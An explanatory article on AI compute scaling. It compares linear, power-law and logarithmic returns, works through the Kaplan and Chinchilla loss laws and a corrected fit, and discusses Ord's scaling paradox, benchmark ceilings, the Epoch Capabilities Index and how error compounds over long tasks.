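# Whether returns to scaling AI compute are linear, and when a 20% capability gain justifies doubling compute

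## What it means for returns to compute to be linear or diminishing

Compute is the arithmetic computers do to build or run an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. People also use the word loosely for the chips that do the arithmetic, or for the number of operations a chip can do per second. The distinction affects cost, because a developer can double the operations by using twice as many chips, running the same chips for twice as long, or using chips that are twice as fast, and these have very different prices.

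Developers spend compute on training and inference. In training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal settings until it predicts its training material well. The developer pays for this once, however many people later use the model. Inference is the running of a finished model, and it costs money every time someone asks a question. For most of the past decade, progress came chiefly from larger training runs. More recently, developers have also made large gains at inference by letting a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more operations per question. "Doubling compute" might therefore mean doubling the size of one training run or doubling the work done on every answer. Returns are calculated the same way in both cases, but the extra cost of doubling inference recurs with every use.

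### Linear, power-law and logarithmic returns

The return to compute is the capability gained by using it, where capability means how well the model does things people want done. Returns are linear if doubling the compute always doubles the capability. They are diminishing if each additional unit of compute adds less capability than the one before it, and increasing if each adds more.

Two kinds of diminishing returns come up often in AI. Under a power law, multiplying compute by a fixed factor always multiplies capability by a fixed factor, while under logarithmic returns it always adds a fixed amount of capability. *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, a blog post from just a tourist, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

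Suppose that one doubling of compute makes a model 20% more capable. The 20% is an illustration. It comes from no experiment, and its only job is to make the arithmetic concrete. Starting from a model with 1 unit of compute and a capability of 1, successive doublings go like this:

| Doublings | Compute | Capability if linear | If a power law (×1.2 each time) | If logarithmic (+0.2 each time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
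| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.44 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 1.73 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 2.07 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 2.49 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 6.19 | 3.0 |

The power law and the logarithm agree exactly after one doubling and differ by about 3% after two, a gap that test noise can easily hide. After ten doublings, the power law gives a model 6.2 times as capable as the starting model, while the logarithm gives one only 3.0 times as capable. Knowing only that the last doubling brought a 20% gain is therefore not enough to tell which curve applies, and the curves differ most when spending is highest.

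The power law can be written as A = C^g, where C is compute and A is capability, both relative to the starting model. If doubling C multiplies A by 1.2, then 2^g = 1.2, so g = log2(1.2) = 0.263. Ten times the compute then gives 10^0.263, or 1.83, times the capability. Doubling capability takes 2^(1/0.263), or about 14, times the compute. Doubling it again takes another factor of 14, so four times the capability requires nearly 200 times the compute.

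Economists call a number like g an elasticity, which is the percentage change in output divided by the percentage change in input, for small changes. At g = 0.263, 1% more compute gives about 0.26% more capability. An elasticity of 1 means linear returns, and anything between 0 and 1 means diminishing returns. In a power law the elasticity is the same at every scale, so one number can describe the whole curve. On the logarithmic curve it falls as the model improves, from 0.29 at the start to about 0.10 after ten doublings. At that point another doubling still adds 0.2, but this is a gain of only 7%.

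When people say that scaling has "hit" diminishing returns, they may mean only that the curve is flattening, which a power law with a small exponent does from the first doubling, or they may mean that new models are doing worse than the known curve predicted. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a two-sentence note on Gwern Branwen's website, reserves the phrase for the second meaning. A disappointing new model is evidence of such a shortfall only if someone first calculated what the curve predicted for it.

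### The next unit, the average unit and the next year

A developer deciding whether to buy more compute needs to know the marginal return, which is the capability the next unit adds. When returns are diminishing, the marginal return is always lower than the average return, which is total capability divided by total compute. In the power-law column of the table, the first unit of compute produced a capability of 1 and the second added only 0.2. The average over both is 0.6, three times what the second unit added. The gap is wider for very small additions. In any power law the marginal return is g times the average, so here a very small addition adds about 26% as much capability per unit of compute as the average so far.

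Under the power law, each doubling adds more capability than the last, but each added unit of compute adds less, which is easy to miss when counting progress per doubling. The first doubling adds 0.20 to capability and takes one unit of compute, while the tenth adds 1.03 and takes 512. The gain per unit therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.002, a hundredfold drop. On the logarithmic curve it falls about five hundredfold. Whether the tenth doubling is worth buying depends on the price of those 512 units and on what the extra capability earns, neither of which the curve shows.

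Capability can rise quickly each year even when returns to compute are diminishing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings. If each doubling raised capability by 20%, compounded, capability would rise about 53% a year, even though doubling it would take 14 times the compute. On the logarithmic curve, the same growth in compute would add a steady 0.46 a year, so capability would grow linearly while compute grew exponentially. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, similarly contrasts impressive progress over time with unimpressive progress per unit of resources. Better methods also raise capability from year to year, so a fast annual trend doesn't measure the return to compute.

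### Twenty per cent of what?

All of this arithmetic works only if capability is measured on a scale where a 20% increase is meaningful, and on many of the scales in use it is not.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Epoch chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius, and Epoch warns that absolute values on the index are "meaningless by themselves", although differences between models can be compared. A model "20% better" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 156, a gain of 26 points. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the differences between models would be the same, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 30 and a 20% improvement would be 6 points.

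Percentage gains are more meaningful for a time horizon than for an index score, because zero minutes is a true zero. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines the time horizon as the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rough conversion, a 20% gain on the index, or 26 points, would make the horizon about 37 times as long, while a 20% longer horizon would correspond to only 1.3 index points.

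Whether returns to compute count as diminishing can depend on how capability is measured. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of compute added 5 points to the index. Returns measured in index points would be logarithmic, and therefore diminishing. But the same models' time horizons would double with each doubling of compute, so returns measured in task length would be linear. So a claim that returns are or are not linear is incomplete unless it specifies the measure of capability.

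Test scores pose a separate problem because they cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI tested models of different sizes on 23 programming problems and found that a logarithmic measure of success followed a smooth power law in compute. In *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2023) redrew the chart, converting compute to dollars on the assumption that GPT-4 cost $100m to train, and the score to the chance that a program works. On the redrawn chart, a $10m model succeeds about 64% of the time and a $100m model about 74%. Extended far beyond the data, the curve reaches just over 91% for a $1tn model.

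Going from $10m to $100m is a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings. It raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, which means 16% more working programs or 28% fewer failures. Per doubling, that is about 3 points, 4.5% more successes, or 9% fewer failures. All of these are well below 20%, but they come from one set of problems and one family of models, so the figure may differ elsewhere. The gain in percentage points also shrinks with scale, to about 1.3 points per doubling over the 13 doublings from $100m to $1tn.

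### Why the spending grows anyway

Returns to compute are diminishing on nearly every technical measure, yet developers keep buying more of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute for a current frontier training run costs about $500m and projects $1bn to $10bn for the next generation. It also warns that developers will need ever-larger investments to sustain the same rate of improvement, and treats the hundreds of billions of dollars going into the field as a bet on uncertain returns. This raises the question of why anybody makes that bet if 14 times the compute only doubles capability.

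Lohn argued in 2023 that "even shrinking jumps in performance from scaling may continue to justify the rising costs," because a model's usefulness need not track its technical score. A small improvement may be very valuable if it takes a model past a threshold that matters to the user. Lohn's simple example is multiplication. A model writes the answer one digit at a time, and a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong, so a modest rise in accuracy per digit can turn a model that almost never multiplies correctly into one that usually does. Lohn suggests that writing a best-selling novel or an original piece of malware might work the same way, but also thinks such abilities may prove more predictable than they look once researchers break them into simpler parts.

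Lohn was far from sure that the bet was good. A larger model costs more to run as well as to train. Under the method then used to divide compute between model size and data, he estimated that the cost of each use rises with the square root of the training cost, so doubling the training budget makes each answer about 41% more expensive. Developers can also improve performance without more training compute. The record on the same programming benchmark was then 94.4%, and it was set by adapting GPT-4 rather than by training a larger model. Lohn calculated that reaching that score by scaling alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars. Because a developer can spend money on research instead of chips, doubling compute has to be worth its cost and also achieve more than spending the same money on research.

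Lohn saw initial signs that diminishing returns were already reducing interest in the largest models: the growth of training compute appeared to be slowing, and people downloading free models overwhelmingly chose small ones. As Lohn pointed out, the download figures exclude the proprietary models that the most demanding customers pay for. Developers have since kept spending more on training, even though they could see the same diminishing returns. The $500m run in the 2026 assessment costs five times what Lohn assumed for GPT-4.

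That does not prove them right, since companies can all overspend at once. But it does show that the shape of the curve is a poor guide to whether more compute is worth buying unless you also know what the output is worth. In Lohn's example, the step from 64% to 74% cost an extra $90m. That could be cheap for a company whose customers would hand over whole projects at 74% but not at 64%, while the same ten points might bring in almost nothing if customers have to check every program anyway.

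## How training compute lowers prediction error

Training directly improves only prediction. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each point, gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%. Whatever a developer later earns from a larger training run starts with a lower loss, and researchers have measured compute's effect on loss more carefully than any later step.

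### Fitting a curve to hundreds of small models

Training a frontier model several times to find its best size would cost too much, so researchers train many small models instead. They vary the number of parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) and the number of training tokens, measure each model's loss, and fit a curve they can extend to larger models. Weng (2026), in her review *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, calls these scaling laws "one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning" and treats them mainly as a guide to dividing a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data.

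Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured the loss on text they had kept out of training. The models' proportions hardly mattered: changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 moved the loss by only a few percent. Parameters, data and compute mattered a great deal, and the loss fell as a power law in each, provided the other two were not holding the model back. For compute, divided in the best way between a larger model and longer training, they found

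L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C the compute and C₀ a constant. Doubling C multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, which is a cut of 3.4%. Ten times the compute cuts it by 11%. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute. The exponents for parameters (0.076) and data (0.095) are larger, so doubling either one, with plenty of the other, cuts the loss by 5% or 6%.

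The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, with no sign of flattening at the top of that range. Kaplan and colleagues nevertheless wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss". Their formula doesn't include this flattening. In it, loss keeps falling toward zero as compute grows, as though a good enough model could predict every next word with certainty.

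### A floor under the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the equation. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Their sum is the reducible loss. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

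Compute, C, can be calculated from the N and D in this formula. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections, so C ≈ 6ND. Halving the parameter term takes 1/0.34 = 2.9 doublings of N, and halving the data term takes 1/0.28 = 3.6 doublings of D. Because compute is proportional to N times D, doing both takes 2.9 + 3.6 = 6.5 doublings of compute. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to C^(−1/6.5), or C^−0.154, if the developer divides each compute budget between N and D to minimize loss. The general formula for 0.154 is αβ/(α + β). One doubling of compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^−0.154, or 0.90, which removes about 10% of it.

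To test their results, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the parameter term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94. Doubling the compute by making both the model and the dataset 41% larger lowers the terms to 0.074 and 0.148, and the loss to 1.91. The reducible loss falls by 10%, from 0.247 to 0.222, but the total loss falls by only 1.3%, because the reducible part was just 13% of it. The probability the model typically gives to the right token rises from 14.4% to 14.8%.

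The gap between the two percentages widens with scale. By one of the team's estimates, the best use of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, around the size of today's largest runs, is to train a trillion-parameter model on 26.5 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.80. Doubling compute from there would still remove about 10% of the reducible loss, but only 0.6% of the total loss.

Kaplan's 3.4% and Chinchilla's 1.3% conflict less than they appear to. On the Chinchilla curve, the percentage fall in total loss per doubling shrinks steadily as loss approaches its floor. It matches Kaplan's at about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, within the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied. A straight line fitted there would seem to describe the data well but would overestimate the gains at larger scales. This reconciliation is only rough, because the two teams used different text and counted parameters differently.

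### Dividing the budget, and a corrected fit

The two papers gave developers different advice about how to use more compute. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. Hoffmann's team traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments a model makes as it trains. Developers reduce this rate on a schedule over the course of a run, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model. Losses measured partway through a long schedule are higher than they would be if the schedule had matched the shorter run, so shorter runs looked worse than they were.

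To test this, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better on all 19 parts of a standard collection. On ordinary web pages, its error was 3.5% lower, about what Kaplan's law would give for a doubling of compute. The team had also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), which may explain some of the gain. A developer following the older advice could therefore gain about as much from using compute differently as from doubling it.

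The fit contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original paper's charts, fitted the same formula again, and got noticeably different constants. The original team confirmed that their optimiser had stopped too early because the code averaged the errors instead of summing them. The original paper also rounded the data exponent to 0.28 from the 0.2849 in its source file, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The new fit implies that a model should have about 20 training tokens per parameter, which matches Chinchilla, whereas the old fit implied about 70.

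| | Published fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Parameter exponent α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Compute exponent αβ/(α + β) | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss removed by a doubling | 10% | 12% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 91 times | 49 times |
| Total loss at Chinchilla's size | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Fall in total loss from a doubling there | 1.3% | 0.9% |

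The last five rows are calculated from the constants. In the corrected fit, each doubling of compute removes a larger share of the reducible loss, but the reducible loss is smaller, so total loss falls by less. Total loss falls by about 1% per doubling in both fits, but the fits differ much more in the compute needed to halve the remaining reducible loss.

Later work has mostly supported the advice to scale parameters and data together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice holds under various changes to the inputs, because α and β are close enough to keep the best ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant.

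Mistakes in dividing compute between model size and training data also waste fairly little of it. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the bias in one popular fitting method, applied to published Llama 3 data, would waste about $1.4m, or 6.5% of a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it, but its predictions of loss get worse as the compute gap widens between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicts. Outsiders often can't check such forecasts. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that 45 used a power law, but most left out details needed to reproduce the fit.

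### Why the loss may follow a power law

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason for the curve's shape as still unclear. One possible explanation is that some patterns in language are far more common than others, and small models learn only the most common ones. Larger models also learn rarer patterns, which help predict fewer tokens. If the frequencies of the patterns follow a power law, the error from the patterns a model hasn't learned does too.

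The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes a different mechanism, proposed by researchers there. A model represents each concept as a direction in an internal space with a few thousand dimensions, and the number of dimensions is the model's width. It has many more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap and interfere. The theory predicts that doubling the width halves the error from this interference, regardless of how common the concepts are. The researchers measured an exponent of 0.91 for this relationship in open models with between 100 million and 70 billion parameters, against the predicted 1.

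This fits the Chinchilla formula quite well. The number of parameters grows roughly with depth times the square of width, so if developers increase depth and width together, it grows as the cube of width. If error is inversely proportional to width, it therefore falls as about the one-third power of the number of parameters, close to the fitted exponent of 0.34. The theory also implies that this source of improvement ends once the width matches the number of tokens in the vocabulary, because the overlap can then disappear. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes a separate part of the loss to depth, with the layers reducing error mainly by averaging, much as repeated measurements do.

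Better training methods might make the curve steeper. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that theory for simpler networks and training procedures suggests exponents of about 0.5 for both parameters and data, and they urged researchers to raise the exponents measured in their study. Exponents of 0.5 would give a compute exponent of 0.25, so doubling compute would remove 16% of the reducible loss. Returns would be better than today's but would still diminish.

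### When new text runs short

This assumes that developers can keep finding new text. If parameters and data grow in equal proportion, each doubling of compute requires about 41% more text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens. According to the essay *The sample efficiency black hole*, frontier models already train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while a person hears and reads roughly 200 million before adulthood.

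Suppose a developer at Chinchilla's size had no more text and could only enlarge the model. The data term would stay at 0.163, in effect becoming part of the floor. Doubling compute by doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.9% instead of 1.3%, and each further doubling would lower it by about a fifth less than the one before. Even an infinitely large model would remove only a third of the reducible loss on the published fit, or about half on the corrected one.

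Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Chinchilla was trained on its Wikipedia articles 3.4 times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports about 400 training runs that tested the effects of repetition. Up to about four passes, repeated text was almost as good as new text. The benefit then shrank quickly, and by 40 passes further repetition was worthless. Repetition also changed the best way to divide compute between model size and passes over the text. With about 25 billion tokens of unique text and 10^22 FLOP, a model with 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 passes reached a loss of 2.359. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for 7.1 passes had a slightly worse loss of 2.376.

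These limits partly reflect the training methods. *Pre-training under infinite compute* studied training with only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute. The experiments penalised large parameter values 30 times more strongly than usual, which stopped the models from memorising the text, and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. Existing methods would have needed about five times as much data to match the loss this approach was converging on. The scale was tiny by frontier standards, but the result suggests that compute can substitute for some of the missing text.

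### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord judges the same curves harshly in his essay for Forethought. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. With Kaplan's exponents, the compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but Ord notes that the powers they deal with are rarely above 3. The people who first saw these curves were still so impressed that they built their companies' strategies around them.

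Ord's arithmetic is correct, but it depends heavily on his definition of accuracy. Here is what one doubling of compute does at Chinchilla's size, on the published fit, under four possible definitions:

| Measure of accuracy | Change from one doubling |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal of total loss (Ord's measure) | +1.3% |
| Typical probability given to the right token | +2.5% |
| Reciprocal of reducible loss | +11% |
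| Probability given to a whole passage of 100 tokens | about 11 times higher |

All four rows describe the same improvement in the same model. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one row, and none measures what a user can do with the model.

Ord's measure also doesn't subtract the irreducible loss. If that loss is 1.69, no amount of compute can halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, so the difficulty of halving it is little evidence about returns. With the irreducible loss subtracted, the compute required grows much more slowly, as the 6.5th power of accuracy on the published fit or the 5.6th on the corrected one. Improving accuracy by 20% on this measure would take about three times the compute.

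In the Chinchilla results, the curve of total loss against compute bends away from a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so the resources required to lower loss further grow faster than any fixed power. Ord argues that this makes the returns to scaling worse. But a floor below which loss can't fall produces the same bend even if the reducible loss follows a perfect power law, so the bend alone can't show whether the power law is also weakening. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed the bend and left it for future work.

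Subtracting the floor also has a weakness, because the floor is estimated from a fit rather than measured directly. Two fits to largely the same experiments give floors of 1.69 and 1.82. That difference is more than half of Chinchilla's reducible loss under the published fit. Ord is therefore right that returns diminish steeply, but one measure of accuracy is not enough to support a figure as specific as the 20th power.

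He does not conclude that developers were foolish to scale, either. He calls the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", but in 2020 a large company could still carry out a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits were enormous. He also suspects that the inefficiency means better methods can be found, since people learn without reading the internet.

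### Falling short of the curve

Returns to scaling have always been poor in Ord's sense, so Gwern Branwen, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, counts returns as diminishing only when results fall short of the known curve. By that standard, Kaplan's experiments showed no diminishing returns, even though each halving of the loss took a million times the compute. Gwern's definition is more useful for spotting a change in the trend, and Ord's for working out how much compute the next improvement will take.

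The cost of training depends on more than the scaling curve. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that compute in a scaling law is an abstract count of the work a model requires, and that the practical burden also depends on how efficiently hardware and software do that work.

In July 2026, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reported that there was little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. Some prominent researchers doubt that scaling can lead to human-level intelligence, and they could be right even if large models continue to reach the predicted loss.

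Gwern's test also depends on the accuracy of the curve. For the trillion-parameter model described earlier, the published Chinchilla fit predicts a loss of 1.80 and the corrected fit predicts 1.88. One more doubling of compute would lower the loss by only about 0.01. A developer who measured 1.88 and compared it with the published fit would see a shortfall larger than the improvement from the last five doublings of compute, even though the model matched the corrected fit.

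## How lower error shows up as capability

Users see whether a model's answers are right and whether it finishes the jobs they give it, but they don't see its loss. Researchers measure this capability by the share of questions a model gets right on a fixed test, an index that combines many tests, the size of the hardest problem it can solve, or the length of the tasks it can complete. The shape of the returns to compute depends on which measure they use.

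### Accuracy on a fixed test

A one-point gain in accuracy removes a larger share of the remaining errors when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 51% removes one wrong answer in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. Accuracy plotted against compute usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while the model does little better than guess, quickly in the middle, and slowly again as it approaches the 100% limit.

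*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, December 2025) fitted an S-curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and concluded that each tenfold increase in training compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points. That figure applies to the flat top of the curve. The curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 FLOP, where it is still rising by about 12 points per tenfold increase. The rate drops to about 3 points at 10^26 FLOP and to less than 1 point beyond 10^27.

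Shukla's curve has little evidence behind it. He chose an S-shape and anchored it to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, which are too few to test where the flattening begins. He also took 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues as the exponent for compute, but in their formula it is the exponent for parameters. The same fit gives an exponent of 0.154 for compute.

Even with better data, the ceiling would produce much of this result by itself. Suppose that the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) double with every tenfold increase in compute. This is a power law, and the percentage gain in the odds never slows. A model that starts at 50% then improves like this:

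| Compute | Accuracy | Points gained | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | – | – |
| 10 | 66.7% | 16.7 | 33% |
| 100 | 80.0% | 13.3 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 88.9% | 8.9 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 94.1% | 5.2 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 97.0% | 2.9 | 48% |

The gain per step falls from 17 points to 3, even though each step removes a larger share of the remaining errors than the one before. Near the maximum score, point gains shrink fastest for the model that is improving fastest, because it soon has few errors left to remove.

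Shukla's own curve rises from 90% to 95% accuracy with 5.6 times the compute, or about 2.5 doublings. Each doubling therefore adds an average of 2 percentage points, which amounts to 2.2% more right answers, 24% fewer wrong answers, or 35% better odds of a right answer. The same fit could be used to argue that a doubling brings more than 20% or that it brings almost nothing.

The 100% ceiling doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Shukla estimates a limit near 95%, and a model approaching that limit would stop improving in odds as well as in percentage points. The cause might be faulty questions that no model can get "right" or a real limit on what such models can learn, and a fit to one nearly solved test can't distinguish between these causes.

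*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses far more data, with about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones across six tests. It estimates the score a developer could attain with a given amount of training compute, after the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. For each test, it fits an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores, the level that only about one model in fifty exceeds. At 10^24 FLOP, the attainable score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

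They then checked whether curves fitted to one batch of models held for the next. The curves held on four of the six tests, where the share of newer models under the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98%. On mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of that rise may reflect more training compute per parameter, but a developer who had estimated the return to compute from the early mathematics scores would have been badly wrong within a few years.

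### An index made from many tests

Once models near the top of a test, researchers switch to a harder one, and scores on the old and new tests aren't comparable. The ECI is a way around this. Epoch assigns each test a difficulty and a steepness, and each model a capability, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known scores through an S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, and d and s are the test's difficulty and steepness. Rearranging gives ln(odds) = s(c − d), where the odds are right answers divided by wrong ones. Adding 5 points to c therefore multiplies the odds on a given test by the same factor whether the model started at 50% or 95% correct.

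This removes the ceiling, as long as some tests remain hard enough to separate the best models. The model in the table above gained fewer and fewer points of accuracy, but its score on an index of this kind would rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. The score would therefore grow with the logarithm of compute, while the odds of a correct answer would grow as a power of compute.

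Differences on the ECI are therefore more comparable than differences in accuracy. But the equal spacing comes from the formula, and nobody has shown that moving a model from 130 to 135 takes as much work, or helps users as much, as moving one from 145 to 150.

When Zhang and colleagues broke their six test scores into independent components, the first three accounted for about 95% of the differences between models, but only the first rose clearly with training compute. This gives some support for using one index to track the effect of compute, but such an index leaves out some of what a model can do.

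### The hardest problem a model can solve

Another approach is to make problems steadily larger until the model fails. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models from one family, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models had to add up a list of numbers, check whether brackets were properly nested, say whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, or find the item at a given position in a list. Problems had 2 to 500 items, with 100 examples of each size. The models could write out their reasoning before answering.

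At every model size, the chance of success fell roughly exponentially as the problems grew. The researchers measured capability by the scale of that decline. On addition, this scale rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest, growing as the number of parameters to the power of 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85). Doubling the parameters therefore made the solvable list 1.61 times as long. The best estimates of the exponent were below 1 on all four tasks, so solvable problem size grew less than proportionally with model size.

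Gains in problem size can be expressed as percentages, as gains in time horizon can, but only within one task, because there is no standard for how many brackets are as hard as 100 additions.

Laber and colleagues measured returns to parameters, not compute. If a developer enlarged the model and its training text together, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, doubling the compute would give 41% more parameters, and the addition result would imply that the model could solve lists 27% longer. This conversion is only a rough guide, because the five models are compressed copies of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1, built on existing models that were not all alike. The larger models also didn't use noticeably fewer tokens to reach correct answers, so token savings wouldn't offset the higher cost of running them.

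### When one mistake spoils the whole task

We would expect the exponential decline in those experiments if the model had a small, fixed chance of error on each item and a single error made the whole answer wrong. The same reasoning underlies Lohn's multiplication example and applies to many long jobs.

Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability ε and never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps is (1 − ε)^n. The 50% horizon, the number of steps it completes half the time, is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε), or about 0.69/ε when ε is small. At a 1% error rate, the horizon is about 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.8% raises accuracy per step only from 99% to 99.2%, but lengthens the horizon to about 86 steps.

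What that does for a user depends on how long the job is:

| Steps in the task | Success at 1% error | Success at 0.8% error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 92.3% | 1.02 |
| 69 | 50.0% | 57.5% | 1.15 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.03% | 7.5 |

So the same improvement can raise the success rate by 2% or multiply it by 7.5. The large multiples occur where success rates are very low, and a model that fails a 500-step task 98% of the time is not much use to someone who needs it done once. It could still be useful to someone who can easily recognise a correct result and try again, because the improvement cuts the average number of attempts per success from about 150 to about 55.

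On a task of fixed length, returns first increase and then diminish as the model improves, even if each doubling of compute cuts the error rate by the same percentage. For a 500-step task, the first 20% cut in the error rate multiplies the success rate by 2.7. Once the error rate is down to 0.1%, another 20% cut raises the success rate from 61% to 67%, a factor of about 1.1.

The horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, so a 20% cut in errors makes it 25% longer from any starting point. If the error rate falls as some power of compute, the horizon grows as the same power. So even when steps are chained together, returns are linear only if each doubling of compute halves the error rate. To lengthen the horizon by 20%, a doubling has to remove a sixth of the errors. On the published Chinchilla fit, the reducible loss falls by 10% per doubling. If errors per step fell at the same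 rate, the horizon would grow by 11% per doubling, but errors on a task may not follow the loss that closely.

### The illusion of diminishing returns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is. When a model is already accurate on single steps, further gains look small on a short test but can greatly lengthen the tasks it completes. The paper then tests how well models carry out a long plan when they are given the plan and all the necessary facts.

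The researchers chose a simple task. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its value and add it to a running total. They tested open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and asked them to answer without written reasoning.

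All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, so a one-step test would hardly have distinguished them. Over many turns, the larger models stayed accurate much longer, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues describe the benefit of model size as non-diminishing, but they declined to fit a scaling law because neither model family had more than four sizes. As in Laber's experiments, the input was parameter count rather than compute.

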